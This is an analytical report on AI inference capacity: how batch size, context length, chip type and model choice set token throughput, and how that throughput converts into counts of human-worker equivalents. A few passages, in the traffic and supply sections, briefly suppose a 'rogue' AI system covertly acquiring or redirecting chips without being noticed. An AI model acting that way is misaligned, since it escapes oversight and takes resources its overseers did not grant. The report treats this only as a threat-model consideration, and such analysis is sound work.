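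Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange in which the model reads the whole prompt from scratch. An agent working for hours can avoid that rereading if the operator keeps its cache in memory between requests. Suppose a rack runs agents that each hold 128,000 tokens and write 35 tokens a second. At 30% of its rated bandwidth and with a 5-millisecond delay per step, the rack has time in each step to read the model's weights and the caches of about 800 agents, which yields 28,000 tokens a second. Epoch AI's figure for single requests of the same length works out to about 10,000 tokens a second per rack. Real agents probably fall between these two figures, because they keep reading new files and test results as they work.

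### Utilisation

The operations method usually combines all of this into one number, the utilisation rate, which covers waste such as chips running below their rated speed, arithmetic units waiting for memory, and machines sitting idle at night.

The K2.6 example shows the first two. Measured against the 8-bit peak that defines the H100e, a rack writing 400,000 tokens a second has a utilisation of about 7% if we count only output tokens, and 64% if we also count prompt tokens. The estimate of 7 million workers uses a range of 5% to 30%, so the same rack doing the same job can fall near the bottom of that range or far above it. It can exceed the range partly because it runs the weights in 4-bit arithmetic, at twice the 8-bit speed.

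Long contexts make the problem worse. A rack that generates 10,000 tokens a second on requests of 128,000 tokens has an output-only utilisation of about 0.2%, so assuming 5% to 30% would overestimate its output by a factor of 27 to 160.

A company that sells access to a model needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so some sit idle at other times. Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at peak hours and rewarded off-peak use. An operator with a long queue of its own work can keep its chips busy all day, though the same limits on memory and arithmetic apply.

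### What the world's Blackwell chips could write

Epoch AI scaled up its estimate to find how many tokens a second all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran K2.6 and each user got at least 35 tokens a second. These 3.4 million chips, in about 48,000 racks, made up roughly 40% of the world's AI compute.

The three workloads are based on evidence of real use. The average request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, had about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, and Epoch AI rounded these figures up to match a common benchmark. Requests from coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens, and some coding sessions reach several hundred thousand.

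The final column below divides each total by the 8.6 million H100e in those chips.

| Prompt and answer, in tokens | Output tokens per second, all racks | Per H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 2,300 |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 700 |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 58 |

The same chips running the same model generate 40 times as many tokens on the short requests as on the long ones. This range is wider than the 90% interval for any fleet in the earlier table. Two sides with equal compute shares could therefore produce very different amounts of text because one runs its agents with longer contexts.

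At these rates, OpenAI's 870,000 H100e of inference compute could generate between 4 trillion and 170 trillion tokens a day with a model like K2.6. The 19 trillion a day used in the estimate of 7 million workers falls within that range and would be consistent with an average request somewhat longer than 25,000 tokens. The estimate is generous in one respect, because much of OpenAI's fleet was older than Blackwell.

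The number of tokens a chip produces also depends on the model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Moonshot's K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of OpenAI's price is profit, while Moonshot sells close to cost. If so, GPT-5.5 costs nearly four times as much per token to run, and the same chips would produce about a quarter as many tokens.

### Reading capacity off traffic

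Traffic figures avoid guesses about model size and batches, because a company reports how many tokens its systems processed. Google publishes the most useful ones. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, up from about 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. The latest total is about 1.2 billion tokens a second.

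Google hasn't said how many of those tokens its models generated. Epoch AI assumes eight input tokens for each output token, which leaves about 130 million output tokens a second. Thompson (2026), a commentator who tracks AI companies' token counts, assumes three input tokens for each output token when a company reports only a total, which would leave 300 million. The true ratio of input to output might be higher than both estimates if many requests are summaries of long documents or come from coding agents.

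More recent figures cover only part of the traffic. In May, Google's interfaces for outside developers handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of the company's total. By late October they handled nearly 32 billion a minute, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The same growth rate may not apply to Search or the Gemini app, which have different users.

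At the K2.6 rates above, Google's May traffic would need only about 60,000 H100e with 8,000-token prompts and about 160,000 with 128,000-token prompts. DeepMind alone had an estimated 1.58 million H100e five months earlier, roughly 10 to 25 times as many. Research takes a large part of that compute, Google's models also produce images and video, and some chips must be kept in reserve for busy hours. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that companies get far fewer tokens from their chips than a tuned benchmark does, or that their models need more compute per token than K2.6. The throughput in the table is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast.

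Traffic figures have the opposite bias. They measure what customers asked for, so they give a lower bound on what a company could produce, and they combine small models with large ones. A rogue system would have no published traffic, so its output could only be estimated by counting operations and memory reads on whatever hardware it could get.

### Supply against demand

Spare capacity matters to both sides of a conflict because chips that customers are already using are harder to redirect or to rent unnoticed. Epoch AI therefore compared its supply estimate with several rough measures of demand.

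The newsletter Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, including input tokens. The Blackwell chips could handle that traffic with a K2.6-sized model if the requests were short or of medium length.

Heavy use by programmers could push demand for tokens above supply. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from K2.6. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or around a million output tokens each per day if there were 25 input tokens for every output token. About 30 million people worldwide work as software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI every day. If all of those daily users used as many tokens as Meta's staff or Apple's heaviest users, they would need between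 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. At the longest context length, the Blackwell chips could supply only 500 million a second.

Epoch AI found that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length, while its measures of demand were growing about 10-fold. It concluded that a shortage was near or had already begun, mainly for long agent sessions. It expected the price of large models to rise and ordinary users to move to smaller ones.

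The demand side of that argument is weaker than the supply side. Token totals can exaggerate the growth in demand for chips if they rise because people switch to smaller models that cost less per token. Extrapolating from two companies to every daily user also assumes that the heaviest spenders are typical. Rental prices are more direct evidence, and their rise of about 30% in early 2026 suggests that chips had become scarce.

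## How many tokens make one human worker

The number of workers is throughput divided by r, the tokens per second that match one person. Published values of r range from about 1 to nearly 300, so a million tokens per second could equal 860,000 workers or 3,600. The choice of r affects the result more than any other step in the conversion. Most values are based on how fast people handle words. Others use the number of tokens a model spends on work that takes a person an hour, and one compares chips with the brain without using tokens.

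### How fast people handle words

People type about 52 words a minute on average, or 1.2 tokens a second. This counts only finished text and leaves out the writer's thinking and rejected versions, whereas a reasoning model's output includes its false starts. Typing speed therefore understates how many tokens equal one human worker, and it gives the largest workforce of any unit based on words.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, also tried to count thinking in his 2024 essay Situational Awareness. He assumed a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens a minute, or 1.7 a second. Epoch AI estimates that human thought runs at 380 words a minute, which is about five times as fast when converted to tokens. Estimates may differ so much because much human thought isn't in words at all.

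Adults read about 238 words a minute, or 5.3 tokens a second. Throughput counts the tokens a model writes, so reading speed makes sense here only as a rough stand-in for how fast someone can follow a line of reasoning.

Tom Davidson, who forecasts AI progress, used 10 tokens a second for one human worker when he estimated how many copies of GPT-4 OpenAI could run. He meant this to be an overestimate, counting everything a person might write, say and think, so any error should make the AI workforce look too small. He also gives the rate as 10 words a second, which would be 13 tokens.

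All these rates assume that one model token does as much work as one human token, and none of them varies by job.

### Tokens per hour of work done

The alternative is to give a model a task that takes a person a known time and count the tokens it uses:

tokens per human hour = tokens per attempt ÷ (success rate × hours the task takes a person)

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens per attempt at a task that takes a human two hours, and succeeds half the time. It needs 400,000 tokens per success on average, or 200,000 per human hour, so r is about 56 tokens a second. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol et al., 2025) defines the equivalent measure in money, the expected cost of producing one correct answer.

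Tokens per hour of human work is a better unit for agents because it includes everything they do along the way, such as planning, rewriting code and recovering from mistakes. It also accounts for any difference in value between a model's token and a person's. For GPT-5 on software tasks, Denain and colleagues used 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour, or 28 to 280 a second.

Newer evidence is patchy. SemiAnalysis has published examples of its analysts' work with Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, such as turning spreadsheets into dashboards. Work that would take a person eight hours appears to cost roughly $7 to $30 with the model. At the firm's estimate of about $1 per million tokens, that is 7 to 30 million tokens. The total is far smaller if one counts only the tokens written, because the firm's agents read about 300 tokens for each one they write. The firm chose the examples and estimated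 the human time itself.

In *Compute as People*, Milkweed quotes figures for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. An average eight-hour agent run used 29 million input tokens and 499,000 output tokens and cost $123, compared with about $1,855 for a human expert.

| Evidence | Tokens read and written per human hour | Tokens written per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench runs | 3.7 million | 62,000 |
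| SemiAnalysis's analyst work | 0.9 to 3.8 million | 3,000 to 12,000 |

The RE-Bench row assumes that an eight-hour run is worth eight hours of an expert's time. That is generous to the agents, since METR (2026) notes that they did better than people on RE-Bench with small budgets and worse with large ones.

The totals in the table are similar, but the written tokens differ by a factor of 5 to 20. Other agents also read far more than they write. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) found that in coding-agent records from the software company JetBrains, the median call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as the model wrote. Dividing a throughput of written tokens by a per-worker count that includes reading will therefore give far too few workers.

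Measuring in money avoids some of this trouble, because a bill covers input and output tokens at their own prices. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that output was 2.7% of the tokens its coding agents processed but 51.1% of the cost. However, prices include the seller's profit, and the cost of having AI do an hour of human work varies widely. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated this hourly cost in December 2025 from a chart of performance against spending. His estimates range from $0.40 for Grok 4 on the tasks where it was most economical to $350 for OpenAI's o3 on the longest tasks it could manage. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the latter matching the cost of a human engineer.

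Ord warns that the chart may overstate OpenAI's prices, and his method probably overstates costs as well. He divides the spending limit a model needs by the length of task it completes half the time, but that limit also has to cover its successes on much longer tasks. Pricing the successful runs individually gives about 3% of the human cost.

### Why the rate moves

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software fixes, four times each. Human experts had estimated how long each fix would take a professional, and those estimates predicted token use only weakly. About 7% of the fixes estimated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average fix estimated at over an hour.

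When the same model repeated the same fix, its longest run typically used twice as many tokens as its shortest, and could use 30 times as many. Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per fix than GPT-5, and a gap remained on the easy fixes that every model solved. So a rate measured on one model can be badly wrong for another, even on identical work.

The models generally used more tokens on the 100 fixes that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens on each unsolved fix, and Kimi K2 used about 2 million. An estimate based only on successful runs would leave out the tokens used on failures.

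In everyday use, the link between tokens and work is looser still. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. When an engineer's token use doubled from one week to another, the number of commits (saved code changes) rose by only about 10%. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users. Commits are a crude measure, and employees also used agents for research and planning, so some of the extra tokens went to useful work that the study didn't measure. Even so, a company's token bill is a poor measure of how many human workers its AI use is equivalent to.

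### The brain as a unit

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to do tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, which may be very hard to create. The brain-based count of OpenAI's workers uses this rate.

A computer of that speed running GPT-5, at 100 to 600 billion operations per token, would generate 1,700 to 10,000 tokens a second. At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second per person, that equals the output of 170 to 1,000 people, so the brain unit gives far fewer workers than the token units do.

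The gap arises because Carlsmith's figure estimates the hardware a human-level mind might need, given software nobody has written. It doesn't measure how much work a current model does per operation. If a new model needs half as many tokens to fix a bug, the task-based count of workers doubles, while the brain-based count stays the same. The brain-based count also leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits real systems. It is most useful for imagining a future AI whose design is unknown, and is a poor guide to what the chips can do today.

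### Corrections for hours, quality and impossible tasks

Dividing throughput by r gives the number of people who would have to work at once. Matching that throughput around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes three times as many employees. Epoch AI's figure of 7 million workers already includes this factor, because the calculation divides the tokens produced in 24 hours by the tokens a person produces in an eight-hour workday.

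Capability per token, q, is the number of human tokens that one model token replaces. If a person thinks at about 30,000 tokens an hour and GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do the same work, q is between 0.03 and 0.3. For translation, where GPT-5 needs fewer tokens than a person, q is above 1. An estimator who starts from a human word rate should multiply the workforce by q, but one who starts from the task-based unit should not, because that unit already accounts for q.

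The number of workers also depends on how accurate their work must be. Epoch AI compared models released up to May 2025 and found that halving the error rate typically made a model two to six times slower. An operator who can tolerate more mistakes may therefore get several times as many workers from the same chips.

**Impossible tasks.** Some tasks are beyond a model at any token count, so no value of q can represent them. It is best to state which tasks the worker count covers. Scaling the count down by the share of tasks the model can do is wrong, because the tasks it can't do limit how much of its other work is useful. Suppose agents can do 90% of the hours in a job and people must do the other 10%. A hundred people doing only that 10% can support 900 human-equivalent workers, and agents beyond that number add nothing.

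The human share of the work is often hard to see in test results. METR compares agents with skilled contractors who are new to the project, on tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading, and says most jobs are messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company stepped in at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

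### Counting speed once

The worker count T ÷ r already includes speed. In the invented example of 1,000 chips, 2,500 copies at 20 times human speed match 50,000 people. Multiplying 50,000 by 20 would count speed twice and give a false total of one million workers. The mistake is easy to make because forecasts often list a worker count next to a speed multiple without specifying whether the count includes speed.

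Counts of running time leave out how fast and how well agents work. OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the top 1% of users inside the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over many agents. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent-hour could be worth several human hours, or nothing if the agent fails.

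*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) defines a digital employee as one that writes 100 tokens a second for 160 hours a month, or 57.6 million tokens a month. That rate is the speed of a fast model and isn't based on any measurement of humans. By this definition, the world had enough compute for about 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026.

### One throughput, many workforces

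By the estimate in the previous section, two and a half racks of GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6 on short requests could write 1 million tokens a second.

| Unit | Tokens per second per worker | Workers at one moment | Eight-hour workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing | 1.2 | 860,000 | 2.6 million |
| Aschenbrenner's inner monologue | 1.7 | 600,000 | 1.8 million |
| Reading | 5.3 | 190,000 | 570,000 |
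| Epoch AI's thinking speed | 8.4 | 120,000 | 360,000 |
| Davidson's high estimate | 10 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Software tasks, cheapest | 28 | 36,000 | 110,000 |
| Digital employee | 100 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Software tasks, most expensive | 280 | 3,600 | 11,000 |
| Brain, with GPT-5's operations per token | 1,700 to 10,000 | 100 to 600 | 300 to 1,800 |

The token counts used for one human worker differ by a factor of 240. The gap grows to about 700 if one author bases the token count on typing speed and counts workers who each work eight hours a day, while another bases it on the software tasks that use the most tokens and counts workers running at one moment.

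The SemiAnalysis figures don't belong in this table because the agents they describe read enormous amounts of text. The figures imply only 0.8 to 3.5 written tokens a second per worker, which would give up to 1.2 million workers. But on requests with 128,000-token prompts, the same racks would write only about 25,000 tokens a second, enough for 7,000 to 31,000 such workers. That is within the range of 3,600 to 36,000 for software tasks. The agreement is partly luck, since K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 are different models, but the comparison shows why throughput and tokens per worker should come from the same kind of work. For agents, the software-task rows are the best available guide.

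### Where the idea of a worker breaks down

Suppose a translator needs an hour for a page that a model can write in 500 tokens. At 1 million tokens a second, the chips would translate 2,000 pages a second and match 7.2 million translators. That number is correct for translation, but nobody has that many pages to translate, and the same chips would match only 3,600 to 36,000 programmers. The size of an AI workforce therefore depends on the job it is given, unlike the size of a human workforce.

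Other jobs are hard to split among copies. In debugging a complex system, each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts, so 1,000 copies can't each do a thousandth of the work. By contrast, METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 copies could share them out.

METR tested how agents' results change with spending in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR ran six agents from the same starting point and spent over $10,000. The best agents did better than a person would have for the same money up to about $3,000, or some 20 hours of human labour, and worse beyond that. METR attributes this to agents being able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they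 have found those, a second agent mostly repeats the same search.

Copies of a model also tend to fail on the same tasks. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose the agent solves the mixed tasks half the time. Out of 900 tasks, one copy would solve 450. A second copy would add only about 75, compared with 225 if failures were independent, because the model never solves 300 of the remaining 450. For the same reason, no number of copies would solve more than 600.

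Using different models doesn't remove the problem. In the study by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved the same 230 of the 500 fixes, so each failed at most 54% of them. If their failures had been independent, all eight would have failed together on no more than about four fixes. They failed together on 100. Some of those fixes may have been unusually hard or badly specified, but a workforce made up of these models would still fail on them.

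Retries help most when the operator can tell a right answer from a wrong one. METR (2026) cites results for AlphaCode, an older programming system, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Even there, going from 1,000 retries to a million only doubled the success rate. Without an automatic check, the operator has to choose among the answers by voting or with a scoring model, and the gains stop after several hundred attempts.

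Voting cancels mistakes only if they differ. When N copies each make an estimate and their errors have correlation ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

A thousand copies are worth about ten independent ones if the correlation between them is 0.1, and one if they all misread the instructions in the same way.

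## Choosing between many copies and fast copies

When extra copies mostly repeat one another's mistakes, an operator may do better to run fewer, faster copies, though the chips then produce less text in total. On ordinary chips, doubling each copy's speed usually cuts the number of copies by more than half, and the loss in total output gets much worse near the fastest speed the hardware allows.

### Why speed costs throughput

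One way to speed up a copy is to put fewer copies in each batch. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* has measurements for Kimi K2.6 on Nvidia H200 chips, from a company that runs AI models for other firms:

| Copies in the batch | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second for each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 137 | 137 |
| 8 | 731 | 91 |
| 16 | 1,106 | 69 |
| 32 | 1,558 | 49 |

A copy running alone on the machine wrote 2.8 times as fast as each of 32 copies sharing it, but the machine's total output was only one-eleventh as high. At 64 copies the machine ran out of memory, at least with its caches in the usual 16-bit format.

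In real systems, removing a copy from the batch shortens each step a little for the rest, because at every step the chips read each copy's KV cache and send each other data for each copy. The simple formula for one chip and short texts leaves out this work, so under that formula a smaller batch doesn't shorten the step. Reading the weights takes just as long for one copy as for 280.

When copies work on long texts, reading their caches can take longer than reading the model's weights. In Erdil's example, the weights of Mistral Large 2 take up 244 gigabytes, and a copy working on 100,000 tokens of text has a cache of 36 gigabytes. With seven or more copies, the chips spend longer reading caches than weights. Seven copies need 496 gigabytes of reading per step and 70 copies need 2,764, so raising the batch from seven to 70 makes each copy 5.6 times slower and raises total output only 1.8 times.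 An operator whose agents have long histories therefore gives up less total output by running fewer, moderately fast copies than one whose agents have short histories.

The operator can also spread the model over more chips. Each chip then holds a slice of the weights and needs less time to read it. But a language model is a stack of layers, and in each layer the chips have to combine their partial results about four times before any of them can go on. These exchanges take longer as more chips take part. Erdil's simplified formula adds the two times together:

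time per token = reading time + delay
- reading time = bytes of weights ÷ (chips × memory bandwidth)
- delay = layers × 4 × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1)

The table below applies the formula to Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. The calculation uses H100 chips, two bytes per weight, and a batch of about 300 copies, the size at which reading the weights takes as long as the arithmetic.

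| Chips per loaded model | Reading time | Delay | Tokens per second for each copy | Chip time per token, relative to one chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 ms | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 4 | 10.6 ms | 0.6 ms | 89 | 1.06 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 162 | 15 |

Going from one chip to four makes each copy nearly four times faster, so output per chip barely falls. The one-chip row is hypothetical, since the weights don't fit in an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The fastest setup uses 26 chips. Beyond that, the delays grow faster than the reading time shrinks, so each added chip makes the copy slower while using more compute.

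At the best number of chips, a copy's speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth makes it about 26% faster. Groq's chips have up to 24 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's H100, which should make a copy up to 2.9 times as fast. In 2024 the fastest Groq services were two to three times as fast as the fastest on Nvidia chips.

In this simplified formula, running at top speed takes only about three times the minimum chip time per token. Real systems need far more, because the chips also take time to send each other the data itself, and the amount of data grows with the batch. To go fast, an operator has to cut the batch well below the 300 copies that keep the arithmetic units busy.

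### Erdil's frontier

Erdil's full model includes attention and this traffic, estimates delays more accurately, and covers language models that activate only some of their weights. For each language model, it tries many batch sizes and numbers of chips and keeps the setups that no other setup beats on both speed and cost. These setups form a frontier, a curve showing the lowest cost per token at each serial speed.

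An earlier argument by Jacob Steinhardt, which Erdil set out to test, implies that the cost per token rises slowly as a copy gets faster. If there were no delays between chips, an operator could quadruple a copy's speed for each doubling of the cost per token, without limit. The delays put a ceiling on speed, and the cost per token rises steeply near it.

The table below shows two points on the frontier for each of five models, assuming H100s cost $2 an hour. One is the best-value setup, which Erdil expects a provider to choose, and the other is the top speed regardless of cost. All the setups use speculative decoding, with an assumed 80% chance that the large model accepts each drafted token.

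| Model | Best-value speed (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens | Chips | Copies | Top speed (tokens/s) | Chips at top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 | $0.54 | 23 | 197 | 199 | 125 |
| Llama 3 70B | 107 | $0.27 | 7 | 136 | 189 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 61 | $1.31 | 8 | 58 | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | $4.53 | 100 | 213 | 106 | 460 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 116 | $1.10 | 54 | 247 | 215 | 14 |

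At top speed, each group of chips serves a single copy. For Llama 3 70B, seven chips serving 136 copies generate about 2,100 tokens a second per chip, while 24 chips serving one copy generate about eight. The single copy runs 1.8 times faster, but output per chip is about 260 times lower. No sensible operator would go that far, since a slightly lower speed allows a much larger batch.

To find the best-value setups, Erdil assumed that customers value a token in proportion to its speed raised to some power. A power of about 3 fitted the prices and speeds that providers offered in 2024, although the caption to his table of setups gives 4. With a power of 3, a token that arrives twice as fast is worth eight times as much. This strong preference for speed was estimated by fitting one simple curve to a young market.

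Larger models are slower. Among models that use all their weights for every token, speed is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of size, so a model four times as large writes about half as fast. If a model with 8 billion weights writes 400 tokens a second, one with 70 billion should write about 135 and one with 405 billion about 56, in line with the speeds that leading providers offered in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is faster than this rule predicts for its 671 billion weights because it uses only a small part of them for each token.

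Software and hardware improvements shift the whole curve relating speed to cost per token. At a fixed cost per token, Erdil found that speculative decoding made Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast. Each of the Nvidia chip generations he compared added only about 25% to speed at the same cost per token, but halved the number of chips the fastest setups needed.

### AI 2027's example

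Dean works out two extremes for the 10-trillion-parameter model in his AI 2027 forecast, assuming it runs on 1,000 of the specialised inference chips he projects for 2027. Each chip can read 720 terabytes a second from memory.

In the many-copies setup, each chip holds its own set of the model's weights (5 terabytes) and the caches of 440 copies (11 terabytes), with 20,000 tokens of text per copy. The chip reads all 16 terabytes at every step, so each of the 440,000 copies produces 45 tokens a second.

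To run fast copies, ten chips share one set of weights and serve only ten copies. Each step reads about 5.3 terabytes, and the chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each of 1,000 copies produces 1,350 tokens a second.

The fast copies run 30 times as fast as the slow ones, but the chips' total output is about 15 times lower, at 1.35 million tokens a second instead of 19.8 million. At 10 tokens a second per human, the 1,000 chips match 2 million people in the slow setup and 135,000 in the fast one. The chips read 36 gigabytes per token in the slow setup and 530 in the fast one, because each read of the weights is shared by 440 copies in the slow setup and only ten in the fast one.

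Dean's arithmetic also allows a setup between these two that he doesn't list. If ten chips share one set of weights but serve 440 copies, each copy gets 450 tokens a second:

| Setup on 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip per loaded model, 440 copies each | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| Ten chips per loaded model, 440 copies each | 44,000 | 450 | 19.8 million |
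| Ten chips per loaded model, 10 copies each | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The first tenfold gain in speed does not reduce output, and the whole loss comes from the last threefold gain. This seems too optimistic because Dean counts only memory reads and assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. Under Erdil's simplified formula, these delays would add about 4.3 milliseconds per token for a model with Dean's 250 layers on ten chips, on top of the 0.7 milliseconds spent reading memory in the fast setup. Each copy would then write about 200 tokens a second instead of 1,350. Chips designed to avoid such delays could come much closer to 1,350.

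The many-copies figure of 19.8 million tokens a second is also optimistic, because it would require roughly the peak 4-bit calculating rate of all 1,000 chips. A model with 10 trillion active weights needs about 20 trillion operations per token, so that output would take 4 × 10²⁰ operations a second. In Epoch AI's tests of the Kimi models, chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed. At 65%, the chips could write at most about 13 million tokens a second, and the fast setup would reduce output by a factor of 10 instead of 15.

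Dean expects a leading company to choose something between the extremes for the AI researchers it runs on about 6% of its compute:

| Quarter of 2027 | Chips | Copies | Tokens per second for each copy | Model size (parameters) | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 69 million |
| Second | 6,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 116 million |
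| Third | 8,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 180 million |
| Fourth | 10,000 | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 258 million |

The first row follows from the same memory arithmetic if each loaded model spans four chips and serves 300 copies. This setup would need about 86% of the chips' peak calculating rate, before counting attention. The fourth row would be easier to reach if, as Dean expects, better software shrinks the best model to a fifth of its size within the year.

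The fourth row doesn't match the forecast's summary, which has 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words (about 670 tokens) a second each. The table has 430 tokens a second, which is about 320 words, or 32 times the human speed that Dean assumes. The summary therefore works out to 50 million human-equivalent workers and the table to about 19 million. Elsewhere Dean describes an average of around 300,000 copies at 20 times human speed through 2027, which fits only the first quarter. He doesn't reconcile the figures. The table is better to use because its numbers follow from a stated quantity of chips.

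### What companies sold in 2026

The best models of late 2026 run much slower than Dean forecast for early 2027. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* puts Fable 5.2, the top model on that firm's index, at 103 tokens a second, about 12 times Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought. Claude Opus 5 generated 52.8 tokens a second at standard speed, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives a speed of 78.1 tokens a second for an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active for each token.

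Companies also sell faster versions of the same models. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that offered 2.5 times the speed at up to six times the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* lists $150 per million output tokens instead of $25. With the later Opus 5, the fast price was $50, twice the standard $25, for about the same gain in speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price for those two models.

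If the price of a token were proportional to the chip time it takes, the same chips would write a sixth as many tokens at six times the price. Each copy would also use tokens 2.5 times as fast, so the chips could run only one-fifteenth as many copies. At twice the price and the same speedup, they could run one-fifth as many.

Price is only a rough guide to chip time, though. The surcharge for the same gain in speed fell from six times to two within months, probably because pricing changed rather than because cost fell threefold. Anthropic also doubles the price of input tokens in fast mode, even though the gain is mainly in output speed and not in the wait for the first token, according to its *Fast mode*. Customers may also be paying for reliability. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* describes a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the speed, promises more consistent speeds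 at peak hours, and guarantees more than 80 tokens a second at least 99% of the time. An advertised gain of "up to" 2.5 times may also be smaller in practice.

Prices give some information about costs. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI charges more per token for GPT-5.6 prompts longer than 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges a flat rate. In its timing tests, the GPT-5.6 models slowed disproportionately as prompts grew, and the Claude models slowed roughly in proportion to length. Epoch AI still warns that prices don't necessarily reflect the cost of inference.

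Wafer-scale chips offer much larger gains in speed. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer instead of cutting the wafer into many chips as other manufacturers do. By Dean's figures, one wafer can read 21,000 terabytes a second from its on-chip memory, about 2,600 times as much as a B200, but that memory holds only 44 gigabytes.

*How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) shows how Cerebras fits Kimi K3, a 3-trillion-parameter model, onto 59 wafers. Each layer fits on a single wafer, so the wafers don't stop several times per layer to combine partial results. They only pass each layer's output to the next wafer, which takes about 2 microseconds. The 58 handovers add up to about a tenth of a millisecond per token, far less than the 4.3 milliseconds that Erdil's formula gives for ten chips sharing Dean's model.

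The wafers work like an assembly line, so while one handles a token for one copy, the others handle tokens for other copies. There is still a trade-off between speed and numbers, because each copy runs faster when each stage handles a small group of copies at a time, but total output is higher with a large group. Memory caps the number of copies, because each wafer with a full-attention layer has only about 28 gigabytes left for all the copies' caches combined. Cerebras says such systems write 1,000 to over 2,000 tokens a second per copy.

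The wafers are also expensive. Dean estimated that owning one costs $2 million to $3 million, so 59 would cost $118 million to $177 million. By his estimate for a B200, the 72 chips in a GB200 rack cost about $3.6 million, and the rack has enough memory for the same model. The money for 59 wafers could buy 30 to 50 racks.

During 2026 this hardware went from running small models to running some of the best. In February OpenAI used it for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model that wrote over 1,000 tokens a second (Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*). By May Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens a second, nearly seven times the speed of services on ordinary AI chips (VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model*). In August OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model, at up to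 750 tokens a second, or up to 14 times its standard speed, but only to selected customers while capacity grew (OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). OpenAI's deal with Cerebras is for up to 750 megawatts, according to Techzine, compared with about 1,950 megawatts for OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025.

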